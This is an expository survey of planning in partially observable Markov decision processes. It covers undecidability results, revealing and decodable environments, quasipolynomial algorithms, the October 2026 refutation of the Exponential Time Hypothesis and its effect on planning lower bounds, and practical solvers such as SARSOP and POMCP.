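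A small change to the halting construction shows how ties arise. Suppose the agent has an extra action that ends the process, with a reward of 1 if the environment has accepted the record and −1 if it has not. If the machine never halts, the agent does best never to use this action, and the optimal value is exactly 0. If the machine halts, the optimal value is positive but may be extremely small. At a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 after 5.6 × 10¹⁵ steps is worth less than 10 to the power of minus 100 trillion. No algorithm can always distinguish such a value from 0, but an agent would lose almost nothing by treating the two as equal.

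### Success probabilities without discounting

Without discounting, no algorithm can reliably approximate the best success probability, even roughly. In the halting construction, this probability is either above 0.99 or at most 0.01, so an algorithm that could estimate it to within 0.4 would solve the halting problem. Fijalkow and colleagues similarly state that no algorithm can always determine whether the highest probability of reaching a goal is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when it is guaranteed to be one or the other.

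A planner can still search all plans of one step, then all plans of two steps, and so on, and the best success probability it finds will approach the true optimum from below. But it has no general way to compute upper bounds that also converge to the optimum. After a million steps without progress, a much better plan may be one step away or may not exist.

The same thing happens with average rewards. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) cites a 2022 proof that every POMDP has nearly optimal policies that use finite memory. A planner that tests all such policies in order of size will eventually reach one whose average reward is within 0.01 of the optimum, but in general it can't determine when it has done so.

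The highest probability of avoiding danger is easier to approximate than the highest probability of reaching a goal. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a 2025 result that an algorithm can approximate, for any POMDP, the highest probability of staying out of a set of bad states forever. Only the exact question of whether this probability meets a given threshold is undecidable.

The theorem also affects engineers who decide what an agent should observe. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) shows that it is undecidable whether observations can be chosen so that the agent meets a given reward target. The proof builds an environment in which the engineer has no real choice of observations, so solving the design problem would also answer the original planning question.

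### Reaching a goal with probability 1

It is decidable whether some policy reaches a goal with probability exactly 1. The planner can ignore the probabilities in its belief and track only which states are still possible. This turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with a finite number of states, about a million for an environment with 20 states. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as EXP-complete, so in the worst case it provably takes more than polynomial time.

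Answering this question also requires less accurate knowledge of the environment. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol point out in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) that the answer doesn't change if the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. The planner only has to know which transitions are possible.

However, the question becomes undecidable if the agent only has to get arbitrarily close to certainty. In the tiger problem, suppose that opening a door ends the game and the goal is to find the reward. An agent that waits until it has heard the tiger five more times on one side than on the other succeeds with probability 0.9998, and waiting for a larger lead brings the probability closer to 1. But no policy reaches 1, because the sounds could always have been misleading. However long the agent listens, the tiger could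 be behind either door, so the list of possible states stays the same and the simplified problem shows no progress.

### Policies with limited memory

Some goals require an agent to remember more and more as time goes on. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example similar to a version of the tiger problem in which the tiger moves to a random door after each round. The agent must keep opening doors forever but open the tiger's door only finitely many times.

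The agent can wait for a lead of one sound in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. Its mistakes become rare so quickly that the expected total is only about 0.19. An agent with a fixed amount of memory can't keep increasing the lead it requires. If it always waits for a lead of five, it makes a mistake about once in 5,800 rounds, and therefore makes infinitely many mistakes over an infinite horizon.

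It is undecidable whether some policy can achieve a goal of this kind with probability 1. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Tracol prove that the question becomes EXP-complete if the policy may use only finite memory. They show that if any finite-memory policy works, then one with at most 2^(3dN) memory states does too, where N is the number of states in the environment and d measures how complicated the goal is. A planner can therefore stop searching once it has ruled out every policy within that bound. Chatterjee and Chmelík find the same contrast in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* for an agent that has to earn the highest possible average reward with probability 1.

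Restricting the agent to finite memory does not make it decidable whether the agent can succeed with probability above a threshold such as one half. In the halting construction, each successful plan is a finite list, which an agent with enough memory can store, but no algorithm can compute in advance how much memory is enough.

Limiting the number of memory states in advance makes the search finite. The policy for the original tiger problem that waits for a lead of two needs five memory states, three for listening and one for opening each door. With three actions and two sounds, there are about 2.4 billion deterministic policies of that size. A planner is certain to find the best one if it calculates the value of each by solving a set of linear equations. With ten memory states, there are about 6 × 10²⁴ policies. After searching every policy of a given size, the planner can prove that its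 choice is the best of that size, but not that a larger policy wouldn't do better.

### Environments that reveal their state

In the halting construction, the agent's uncertainty grows without limit because it never sees the results of the coin flips. Belly and colleagues consider environments where this cannot happen. A POMDP is strongly revealing if every move to a new state has some chance of producing a signal that identifies that state exactly. If the chance is 0.01 at each step, the agent will go 1,000 steps without such a signal only about 0.004% of the time.

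The table compares these environments with POMDPs in general. "Long-term goals" include conditions on what happens forever, such as returning to a charging station again and again.

| Question | All POMDPs | Strongly revealing POMDPs |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach a goal with probability 1? | EXP-complete | In EXP |
| Can it get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable | In EXP |
| What is the highest probability of reaching a goal, approximately? | Undecidable | In EXP |
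| Can it achieve a long-term goal with probability 1? | Undecidable | EXP-complete |
| What is the highest average reward, approximately? | Undecidable | EXP-complete |

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie proved the last result for strongly revealing POMDPs in September 2026. As an application, they describe unreliable sensors that report either the exact value of what they measure or nothing. Revealing the state makes these problems solvable in principle, but their algorithm takes exponential time, and no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, even if an error of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1 is acceptable.

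Planning can remain undecidable when the agent has weaker guarantees of learning the state. Belly and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if the agent is certain to learn the exact state infinitely often, though some states may never be revealed. In such POMDPs, deciding whether the agent can achieve a long-term goal with probability 1 is EXP-complete for simpler goals and undecidable for some more complicated ones.

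Belly and colleagues also tested their exact algorithm on a strongly revealing version of the tiger problem, where it outperformed agents trained with three standard reinforcement learning methods. Those agents trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about what learning could achieve.

The algorithm is also useful for environments that are not revealing. A planner can add a small chance of revelation to any POMDP and solve the new problem. If the agent cannot achieve its goal with probability 1 even with this help, it cannot do so in the original environment either.

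Some problems are decidable even though the agent may never learn the state exactly. Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, action and observation together determine the next state. An agent that knew the state once would therefore never lose track of it. Most of these POMDPs contain a hidden fact that does not change unpredictably, such as which part of a machine is broken, or where the tiger is until the agent opens a door. The class also includes problems in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know which of several listed models is correct, and has a probability for each.

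In a posterior-deterministic environment, the number of states the agent considers possible never increases. If the agent stays in one part of the environment, either its observations eventually let it distinguish the relevant possibilities with arbitrarily high confidence, or it can have only a finite number of beliefs. Fijalkow and colleagues use these facts to build an algorithm that computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal, and prove that the two bounds converge.

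*Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie et al., 2024) is about agents that receive no observations. If the influence of the starting state wears off over time, an algorithm can approximate the highest average reward, but the exact threshold question is still undecidable. The same difference between approximate and exact questions holds for discounted rewards.

### Whether undecidability matters for real agents

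Undecidability never seems to affect what a real agent does, because every real agent has a limited life and a limited memory. An agent that will take at most a billion steps has a finite-horizon problem, which an algorithm can solve in principle. The agent would also fail in nearly all the environments from the halting construction, whether or not the machine halts. Even if the machine halts after ten steps, a successful plan needs more than 10⁵⁰ times as many steps as the agent can take. In practice, the curse of history is what limits such an agent.

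Limited precision weakens the theorem further, because the halting construction depends on exact probabilities. Suppose a counter stands at 10,000, and the "different" coins come up heads with probability 0.5005 instead of 0.5. Over 20,000 flips, this makes a "different" verdict almost 500 million times as likely as a "same" verdict, even if the record is correct. The environment would then reject an accurate record. An agent that knew the coins' probabilities only to within a thousandth could not tell whether any plan would work, even if it knew that the machine halts. Its main difficulty would be the imprecise model, not the halting problem.

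Even if the theorem doesn't limit the agent's actions, it arguably limits the search for a plan. Engineers often want a controller that eventually completes a task, with no deadline, and they need to know when to stop looking for a better one. The theorem rules out a general test for this. PRISM and Storm, two programs for verifying systems that involve chance, calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a goal. Fijalkow and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that these bounds converge. An engineer who gets bounds of 0.62 and 0.97 may not know whether another week of computing would bring them closer together.

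This reply is correct, but the practical loss is modest. An agent without a stopping test can still act on the best plan it has found once further search no longer seems worthwhile. It lacks proof that no other plan is much better, and it may or may not lose reward. If it discounts future rewards, it can in principle get that proof too, to any accuracy it chooses.

A good heuristic might lead the agent to an excellent plan, but it would not show that no better plan exists. Knowing that the environment belongs to one of the decidable classes would help, and sometimes this is easy to establish. For example, a planner can check in polynomial time whether a POMDP is strongly revealing by looking at each transition for a signal that identifies the new state.

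## Informative observations and quasipolynomial planning

The PSPACE-hardness proof depends on an environment that gives the agent no information about a hidden clause. Real sensors are often noisy, but many give some information about the state at every step. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) shows that if every observation is informative enough, a planner can find a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, however the actions change the state.

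For an input of size n = 1,000, n³ is a billion, the quasipolynomial n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

The result places conditions only on the sensors, which engineers can often improve even when they cannot change the dynamics. For example, a doctor cannot choose how a disease progresses but can order a more accurate test.

### Observability

A belief about the state implies a prediction about what the sensor will show. Suppose two agents hold beliefs b and b′, and let p(o) and p′(o) be the probabilities they give to observation o. The sensor is γ-observable if, for every pair of beliefs,

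Σₒ |p(o) − p′(o)| ≥ γ Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|

If γ is 1, the predictions always differ as much as the beliefs do. If the condition holds only for γ = 0, two different beliefs can lead to identical predictions, and the observation does not help the agent choose between them.

When the agent in the tiger problem listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. An agent that is sure the tiger is on the left expects a sound from the left with probability 0.85, and an agent that is sure it is on the right expects one with probability 0.15. Summed over left and right, their beliefs differ by 2 and their predictions by 1.4, so γ is 1.4/2 = 0.7.

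The condition has to hold for every pair of beliefs, because sensors that distinguish every pair of states may still be useless. Suppose a sensor shows one of four symbols, and the hidden state is one of three clauses in one of two versions:

| Clause | Symbols in version A | Symbols in version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

Any two of the six states produce clearly different observations. But if a coin flip picks the version at each step, all four symbols are equally likely for every clause. Golowich and colleagues use larger sensors of this kind to hide the clauses of a logical formula, which makes planning hard again.

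### Why the agent can forget old observations

A filter is the rule that updates a belief after each action and observation. It is stable if the influence of the starting belief fades over time.

One agent has a correct belief, and another has just lost its memory and considers all states equally likely. From then on, both know which actions are taken and see the same observations. Transitions cannot move their beliefs further apart, because both beliefs go through the same random changes. A single observation can move them further apart, but on average observations bring them closer together, and this effect is larger when the agents' predictions of the next observation differ more. Observability guarantees that these predictions differ as long as the beliefs do, so the disagreement keeps shrinking on average.

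In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left two more times than on the right assigns probability 0.97 to the tiger being on the left. An agent without memory assigns 0.5. If both then hear three sounds from the left, these probabilities rise to 0.9998 and 0.9945.

A planner can therefore ignore everything except the last L actions and observations. For each possible short history, it starts from a uniform belief and updates that belief, and it plans over these histories backward from the end. With A actions and O possible observations, there are about (AO)ᴸ short histories. Golowich and colleagues prove that L needs to grow only like log(SH/ε)/γ⁴, where S is the number of states, H is the horizon and ε is the acceptable loss in total reward. In 2007, Even-Dar and colleagues had proved a slower rate of forgetting, which would have required a window longer than the horizon.

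The constants in the proof are so large that, at γ = 0.5, the bound on the disagreement takes about 12 trillion steps to halve. In practice the agents may agree after a few steps, as they do in the tiger example, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Decodability

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaced observability with a weaker condition. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some rule, possibly randomized, guesses the state correctly from a single observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. A rule that always guesses the same state gives ρ = 0, because it is never right in any other state.

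The robot on a row of four squares can recognize only the goal. When it sees the goal, it guesses correctly. Otherwise, it can pick one of the three ordinary squares at random, so ρ is 1/3. Its sensor has γ = 0 because the three ordinary squares look the same. The table gives the best values of both constants for several sensors.

| Sensor | γ | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds in the tiger problem, 85% correct | 0.7 | 0.85 |
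| Shows the true state half the time and otherwise one of ten states at random | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Recognizes one of four squares | 0 | 0.33 |
| Two versions of each of 1,023 clauses | 0 | 0.001 |
| None, with ten states | 0 | 0.1 |

Observability requires at least as many possible observations as states. Decodability allows up to 1/ρ times as many states as observations.

If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm of Dobson and colleagues finds a policy within ε of the optimal total reward. Its running time is at most a polynomial in the input size multiplied by

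(C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε)/ρ)

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. For any fixed ρ this is quasipolynomial. For an agent with no sensor, the best ρ is 1/S, so the exponent grows in proportion to the number of states and the bound becomes exponential.

Every γ-observable sensor is at least γ²/9-decodable. The proof gives each state a score that depends on the observation and averages 1 for the true state and 0 for every other state. The agent then guesses each state with probability proportional to its squared score. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so the true state's squared score averages at least 1. If the squared scores always sum to at most M, the guess is right with probability at least 1/M.

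Bovy and colleagues proved that planning can be PSPACE-hard even if the agent sees the full state half the time. Such a sensor has a ρ of at least 0.5, so a planner can find a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time. The PSPACE-hardness here comes from requiring an exactly optimal policy.

### Planning without knowing which guess was right

The agent never learns which of its guesses were correct. The algorithm gets around this in six steps:

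1. Find the best guessing rule and add a guess to every observation.
2. Count some of the correct guesses as "reveals", so that a reveal happens with probability ρ/2 at every step, whatever the state. If ρ is 0.5 and the guess is right 80% of the time in some state, about 31% of the correct guesses there count as reveals. The agent does not see which ones do.
3. Choose a window of L = (2/ρ) ln(4H²/ε) steps, rounded up. A reveal almost certainly happens within any L steps. For planning purposes, treat any run that goes L steps without one as over, with no further reward. This costs at most ε/4.
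4. For each possible time of the last reveal, assume that the guess made then was right, and update the belief with the actions and observations since. The agent's overall belief is a weighted average of these beliefs, and each weight is the probability that the last reveal happened at that time.
5. Round the weights to a grid, so that there are finitely many combinations of time step, recent history and weights.
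6. Work backward from the last step to find the best action for each combination.

The method does not require filter stability, because the weights retain the information from the distant past that still matters. Suppose a robot's last two guesses, made one second apart, were "attic" and "basement". At most one can be right, and which is more likely may depend on where the robot was an hour ago. The observations from an hour ago are no longer in the window, but they have already affected the weights. The agent needs only the old weights, the recent history, and the latest action and observation to update the weights.

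Forgetting can be slow even when the sensor is good. Dobson and colleagues give an environment in which the time needed to correct a wrong starting belief grows in proportion to the number of states, although the sensor's quality stays constant when differences between beliefs and between predictions are measured by Euclidean distance. A planner that relied on forgetting would need a very long window in this environment. The new algorithm remains quasipolynomial because ρ also stays above a constant. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for sensors of this kind, and the three researchers extended it to all decodable sensors.

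Informative sensors also limit how much an agent has to remember. Golowich and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, some POMDPs have no nearly optimal policy with a quasipolynomial-size description. For informative sensors with a fixed constant, both algorithms produce policies that need only about (log K)² bits of memory while the agent acts, where K is the largest of the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. Whether less memory would be enough is an open question.

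### Computing the two constants

In each state, the probability of a correct guess is a weighted sum of the guessing probabilities, with weights taken from the model. Maximizing the smallest of these sums is a linear program, which a planner can solve in polynomial time. With ten states and ten observations, the program has 101 unknowns, which are the 100 guessing probabilities and ρ.

A planner has to find the best γ by minimizing the difference between two predictions over all pairs of beliefs that are a fixed distance apart. The absolute values in that distance split the problem into cases, according to which states are more likely under the first belief than under the second. Each case is a linear program, but the number of cases doubles with every additional state, and 50 states give about 10¹⁵. Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the best γ is NP-hard, so probably no method avoids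 exponential growth in general.

This difference affects how much a planner can do without outside help. In the warehouse example, a planner that could only look up transition probabilities one at a time would struggle to discover that the products were independent. Here, a planner with a complete table can compute ρ and the guessing rule, so it doesn't need to be told that the sensors are good.

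### The size of the computation

With ρ = 0.5, the probability that at least one of ten successive guesses is right is above 99.9%. But with ten states, ten actions and ten observations, there are 1,000 combinations of action, observation and guess at each step, so the bound on the number of recent histories in a ten-step window is 10³⁰. A computer that handled 10¹² histories a second would need more than 30 billion years to handle that many.

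The formal guarantee requires a longer window. For a horizon of 100 and an acceptable loss of 1 out of a possible 100, L is 43. The bound on the number of recent histories rises to 10¹²⁹, and with the rounded weights included, the number of combinations exceeds 10³⁵⁰. There are fewer than 10²⁰⁰ complete histories of actions and observations over 100 steps, so a planner would do better to enumerate them all.

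The algorithm becomes faster than exhaustive search at longer horizons. With 1,000 steps and an acceptable loss of 10, its bound is about 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations, while exhaustive search covers about 10²⁰⁰⁰ complete histories. Neither calculation is feasible. The theorem explains why informative sensors make planning easier, but planners that work in practice use other methods.

### A lower bound that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

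Golowich and colleagues also proved that no planner can be much faster on observable POMDPs if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true. ETH is the 1999 conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time 2^(δn) for some constant δ > 0.

The proof repeats the game with a randomly chosen clause over many trials, and the agent now sets several variables at a time. At every step, the sensor shows the full state, including the clause, with probability γ, and a random state otherwise.

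An agent that learns the clause early can set the remaining variables to satisfy it. The formula matters only in trials where the sensor never shows the true state. With 100 variables and γ = 0.25, the agent sets five variables at each of 20 steps, and the sensor never shows the true state in about 0.3% of trials. The environment includes enough trials that, if no assignment satisfies the whole formula, every policy has at least a 50% chance of failing at least one trial. If some assignment does satisfy the formula, the agent can use it in every trial and never fail.

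The number of trials makes the environment large, and log K grows roughly like 2√(γn). A planner that took K^(log K/γ) steps would therefore take about e^(4n) steps, exponential in the number of variables. A planner whose exponent grew more slowly would solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, contradicting ETH. The quasipolynomial algorithm thus seemed close to the best possible.

### The refutation and its practical range

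On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced the first of the two 3-SAT algorithms that refuted ETH. A day later, Anthropic published the second, which an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count the assignments that satisfy a formula.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method using the formula "(x or y) and (y or z)", which has five satisfying assignments. If the two clauses shared no variable, the number of satisfying assignments would be the product of the counts for each clause. The method replaces y in the second clause with a mixture, (1 − T) times y plus T times z, which turns the count into 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the clauses no longer share a variable and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the slope of −2, the algorithm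 recovers the correct count of 5 at T = 0. For a large formula the count is a more complicated polynomial, and the algorithm evaluates it at values of T where the formula nearly splits into small groups.

The gain over exhaustive search grows extremely slowly. Ignoring constants, the exponent falls from n to about n/1.4 for a million variables and n/2.6 for 10⁸⁰ variables, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to Dias and Lima, a constant factor of 3 in the exponent would cancel the gain for every formula with fewer than 10¹²⁵ variables.

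Szeider calculated a threshold of 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, for the version with the best bound. Below that threshold, the algorithm is plain exhaustive search. The version in the main text is exhaustive search below about 2^(10 billion) variables.

Anthropic's algorithm is also far from usable. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved it and calculated how large a formula must be before it beats the best existing methods. For formulas with one clause per variable, this crossover fell from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to 2⁴²⁰, a 127-digit number. Better constants alone won't make the algorithm usable. Majdoddin proves that, for general 3-SAT, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the best existing methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

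Much older algorithms are far faster on formulas that people can write down. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 whose running time grows like 1.618ⁿ. For 100 variables, that is about 8 × 10²⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for exhaustive search. The refutation overturned a 27-year-old conjecture, but it did not make any formula that fits in a computer's memory faster to solve.

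### What is left of the planning bound

The reduction from formulas to POMDPs is still correct, but it no longer rules out faster planning. It shows that a fast enough planner would give a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, and such algorithms now exist. Dobson and colleagues still cite the bound in their November paper and extend it to decodable POMDPs, but the extension also depends on the false assumption that 3-SAT has no subexponential algorithm.

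The refutation does not provide a faster planner either. The proof converts formulas into planning problems, but to use the new algorithms, a planner would have to convert planning problems into formulas of moderate size. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) makes a similar point about several graph problems, for which no suitable conversion is known.

A slightly weaker lower bound probably still holds. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 and prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The October algorithms are consistent with this, because they reduce the exponent by a factor much smaller than any fixed positive power of n.

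Nobody appears to have restated the POMDP bound under this hypothesis, but a general theorem of Brunner and colleagues seems to cover it. The theorem allows reductions that, like this one, produce very large instances. Since log K grows like √n when γ is fixed, we can infer that, if the hypothesis is true, no planner solves every observable POMDP in time K^((log K)^(1−ε)). The change is small, since the old bound had log K in the exponent.

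An even weaker assumption, that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^O(√n), is enough to rule out polynomial-time planning, because a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT that fast. The October algorithms are far slower. For a million variables, √n is 1,000, while the exponent in their running time is about 700,000 even without the constants. Assuming only P ≠ NP is not enough, because the environment is much larger than any polynomial in the size of the formula.

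## Approximate POMDP solvers in practice

The quasipolynomial algorithms are too slow even for small problems, yet by the mid-2000s engineers were solving POMDPs with hundreds of states in seconds. Their solvers plan for only a small part of the possible beliefs. As Dobson and colleagues note, such methods lack either a guarantee of subexponential running time or one that the policy is close to optimal.

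### Why exact planning stops early

Each extra step in the tiger problem squares the number of candidate plans and then triples the result. A plan consists of one of three first actions and a shorter plan to follow for each of the two sounds the agent might hear.

| Horizon | Candidate plans |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 |

The number of plans grows quickly because of the curse of history, which means that a plan must specify an action for every possible series of sounds. A four-step plan has 15 decision points, one at the first step and then two, four and eight at the later steps. With three choices at each point, there are 3¹⁵ plans, or about 14 million. A fifth step raises the number to about 600 trillion.

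The textbook chapter *Exact Belief State Planning* describes how exact value iteration discards useless plans at each horizon before building longer ones. The solver stores each plan as a vector of its expected rewards in each state. In the tiger problem, for example, opening the left door scores −100 if the tiger is on the left and +10 if it is on the right. A plan's value for any belief is the average of these numbers, weighted by the belief. With two states, each plan's value forms a straight line over beliefs from 0 to 1, and a plan is useless if its line is never the highest. Only five two-step plans are useful in the tiger problem, which leaves 3 × 5² = 75 candidates for horizon three instead of 2,187.

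Such savings are common but not certain. *Sondik/Monahan's Enumeration*, a tutorial page, notes that in some problems every plan is the best one for some belief. Having many observations also makes a problem harder, because a plan needs a continuation for each one. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) estimates that a single exact step on Tag, a benchmark with 870 states, could produce more than 10²⁰ vectors. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) notes that the best exact solvers could spend hours on problems with only a dozen states.

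Tracking the state is much easier than choosing actions. According to Pineau and colleagues, robots can update a belief over a million states in real time, but computing an exact optimal policy appears infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

### Planning only for reachable beliefs

A robot that starts from a known belief will never hold most of the other possible beliefs. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau and colleagues introduced in 2003, plans only for a sample of beliefs that can actually arise:

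1. Start with the initial belief.
2. For each belief in the sample, find the best plan that takes one action and then continues with plans already in storage. Keep that plan and discard the others.
3. Repeat step 2 until the plans are long enough.
4. Simulate one more step from the beliefs in the sample, add new beliefs where the current plans are likely to be most wrong, and return to step 2.

With 250 beliefs, the solver stores at most 250 plans, so each round takes polynomial time. The stored plans can also be used for beliefs outside the sample, because the solver can average a plan's rewards using any belief's probabilities as weights.

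In Tag, a robot searches 29 cells for a person who moves away from it 80% of the time. The robot knows its own position but sees the person only when both are in the same cell. PBVI needed fewer than 100 beliefs to outperform QMDP, a quick method that assumes the agent will see the full state from the next step on. PBVI's performance leveled off at about 250 beliefs.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results. Pineau and colleagues prove that the error is at most (Rₘₐₓ − Rₘᵢₙ)δ/(1 − γ)², where Rₘₐₓ and Rₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step and δ is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in the sample. With rewards between −10 and 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, the bound guarantees an error of at most 1 only if δ is at most 1/8,000. A sample of 250 beliefs is far too sparse for that in a problem like Tag.

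SARSOP, the solver of Kurniawati and colleagues, concentrates on the beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. Nobody knows these in advance, because that would almost amount to knowing the solution. The solver therefore keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief and explores the action with the highest upper bound. It drops an action, and the beliefs that follow from it, when that action's upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. The table gives the time SARSOP took in simulation to reach roughly the best reward level from long trial runs.

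| Task | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 870 | 6 seconds |
| Grasping a block by touch | 1,253 | 8 seconds |
| Underwater navigation | 2,653 | 72 seconds |
| Following a person around a home | 5,408 | 16 minutes |
| Crossing an area with an uncertain map | 15,517 | 90 minutes |

SARSOP can get its initial upper bounds by solving the problem as if the agent could see the state, which takes polynomial time. The solver computes this heuristic from the model without advice from an engineer, but the heuristic can be a poor guide by itself. In the underwater task, the vehicle can find out where it is only along the top and bottom edges of the map, and there are rocks near the goal. A planner that assumes it will always know its position often heads straight across. The best policy is roughly to go diagonally to an edge first, which SARSOP has to discover by search.

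### When approximation is easy

*What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (Hsu, Lee and Rong, 2007) offers an explanation for the success of point-based solvers. The paper measures the size of the set of reachable beliefs by its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the set. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

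In the tiger problem, twenty listens can produce about a million sequences of sounds, but seven balls of radius 0.01 cover all the resulting beliefs. One ball covers every case where the tiger has been heard at least three more times on the left than on the right, because those beliefs are all close to certainty.

Hsu and colleagues prove that a planner can approximate the value of the starting belief to within any fixed error ε in time polynomial in the covering number. The covering uses balls of radius (1 − γ)²ε/(4γRₘₐₓ), where Rₘₐₓ is now the largest reward in absolute value. The planner searches through possible futures. When it reaches a belief close to one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses the old value and stops searching from there. The error is small because the values of two beliefs at distance δ differ by at most δRₘₐₓ/(1 − γ). Discounting limits how deep the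 search must go, and the covering number limits how many beliefs the planner must evaluate at each depth.

The theorem only partly explains how Tag was solved in six seconds. The robot knows its own position, so at most about 30 of the 870 probabilities in its belief are above zero at any time. For balls of radius 0.1, this lowers the bound on the covering number from about 10³⁴²⁷ to about 10⁷⁶. That bound is still too large to explain the speed, though the true covering number may be far smaller.

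A more likely reason is that a good policy for Tag leads to relatively few beliefs. However, Hsu and colleagues show that approximating the optimal value to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard even if the beliefs that an optimal policy reaches have a small covering number. The proof encodes the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once and returns to the start, which is hard even though such a route is short to write down.

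A planner can compute a good approximation in polynomial time if it is given a suitable set of beliefs that covers the ones an optimal policy reaches. Without such a set, the problem is NP-hard, even with the same accurate model. This supports the part of the claim that concerns heuristics.

Engineers can recognize some of the properties that keep the covering number low. Informative sensors help because they leave only a few states possible. Very poor sensors can also help if they produce beliefs so smooth that a few numbers describe them. The covering number can also be low when the order of actions doesn't affect the final belief. For example, a robot in open terrain that moves three times north and twice east without checking its position ends up with the same belief whatever the order of its moves.

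### Searching from the current belief

PBVI and SARSOP need a complete table of probabilities, which is impractical for a problem with 10⁵⁶ states. In 2010, Silver and Veness presented a planner called POMCP that needs only a simulator, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. It represents its belief as a collection of sample states, called particles, and runs many simulations before each real action:

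1. Pick a particle at random and treat it as the true state.
2. Choose actions in the simulator. As long as the simulated history is already in the planner's search tree, take the action with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. After that, act at random.
3. Add the total reward to the averages for the histories along the way, and add one new history to the tree.

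The planner takes the action with the highest average return across its simulations. When the real observation arrives, it keeps the particles from simulations in which the same action led to the same observation.

Sparse sampling tries every action equally often, but POMCP runs most of its simulations on the actions that look best. Silver and Veness prove that POMCP's value estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows, provided that the particles represent the belief correctly, but the hardness theorems imply that the number needed can be extremely large.

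DESPOT, which Somani and colleagues introduced in 2013, limits the search tree by drawing a few hundred scenarios in advance. Each scenario has a starting state and a list of random numbers that settle every chance event, so a series of actions has only one outcome within it. With 5 actions, 30 observations and 10 steps, a full tree has about 6 × 10²¹ endpoints, but a tree for 500 scenarios has at most 5 billion. A policy might do well on those 500 scenarios by luck, so DESPOT penalizes complicated policies.

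Silver and Veness tested POMCP on RockSample, in which a Mars rover uses an unreliable long-range sensor to decide which rocks are worth sampling. POMCP had one second per action, while SARSOP had about 1,000 seconds to plan in advance and used a compact description of the problem. The simpler method in the table runs simulations for each possible next action but does not build a tree.

| Grid and rocks | States | Simulation without a tree | POMCP | SARSOP |
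|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 9.5 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 8.7 | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| 15 × 15, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | 7.6 | 15.3 | Too large to run |

In these runs, Silver and Veness helped POMCP and the simpler method by programming them to prefer sampling rocks with mostly good sensor readings, and to leave the map once the remaining rocks all looked bad.

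### The same planner with and without domain knowledge

Silver and Veness ran the planners with and without such hints to measure their effect. The largest test was PocMan, a version of the video game Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. The player sees ghosts only in a direct line, hears them within two squares, and can feel walls and smell food nearby. The player gains 10 points for eating a food pellet and 25 for eating a ghost, and loses 100 for dying and 1 for each step.

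The hints were to chase visible ghosts after eating a power pill, and otherwise to avoid them and not turn back. The planners followed the hints during random play, and POMCP also gave the preferred actions a head start in its averages. The average scores were:

| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation without a tree | 130 | 230 |
| POMCP | 260 | Over 300 |

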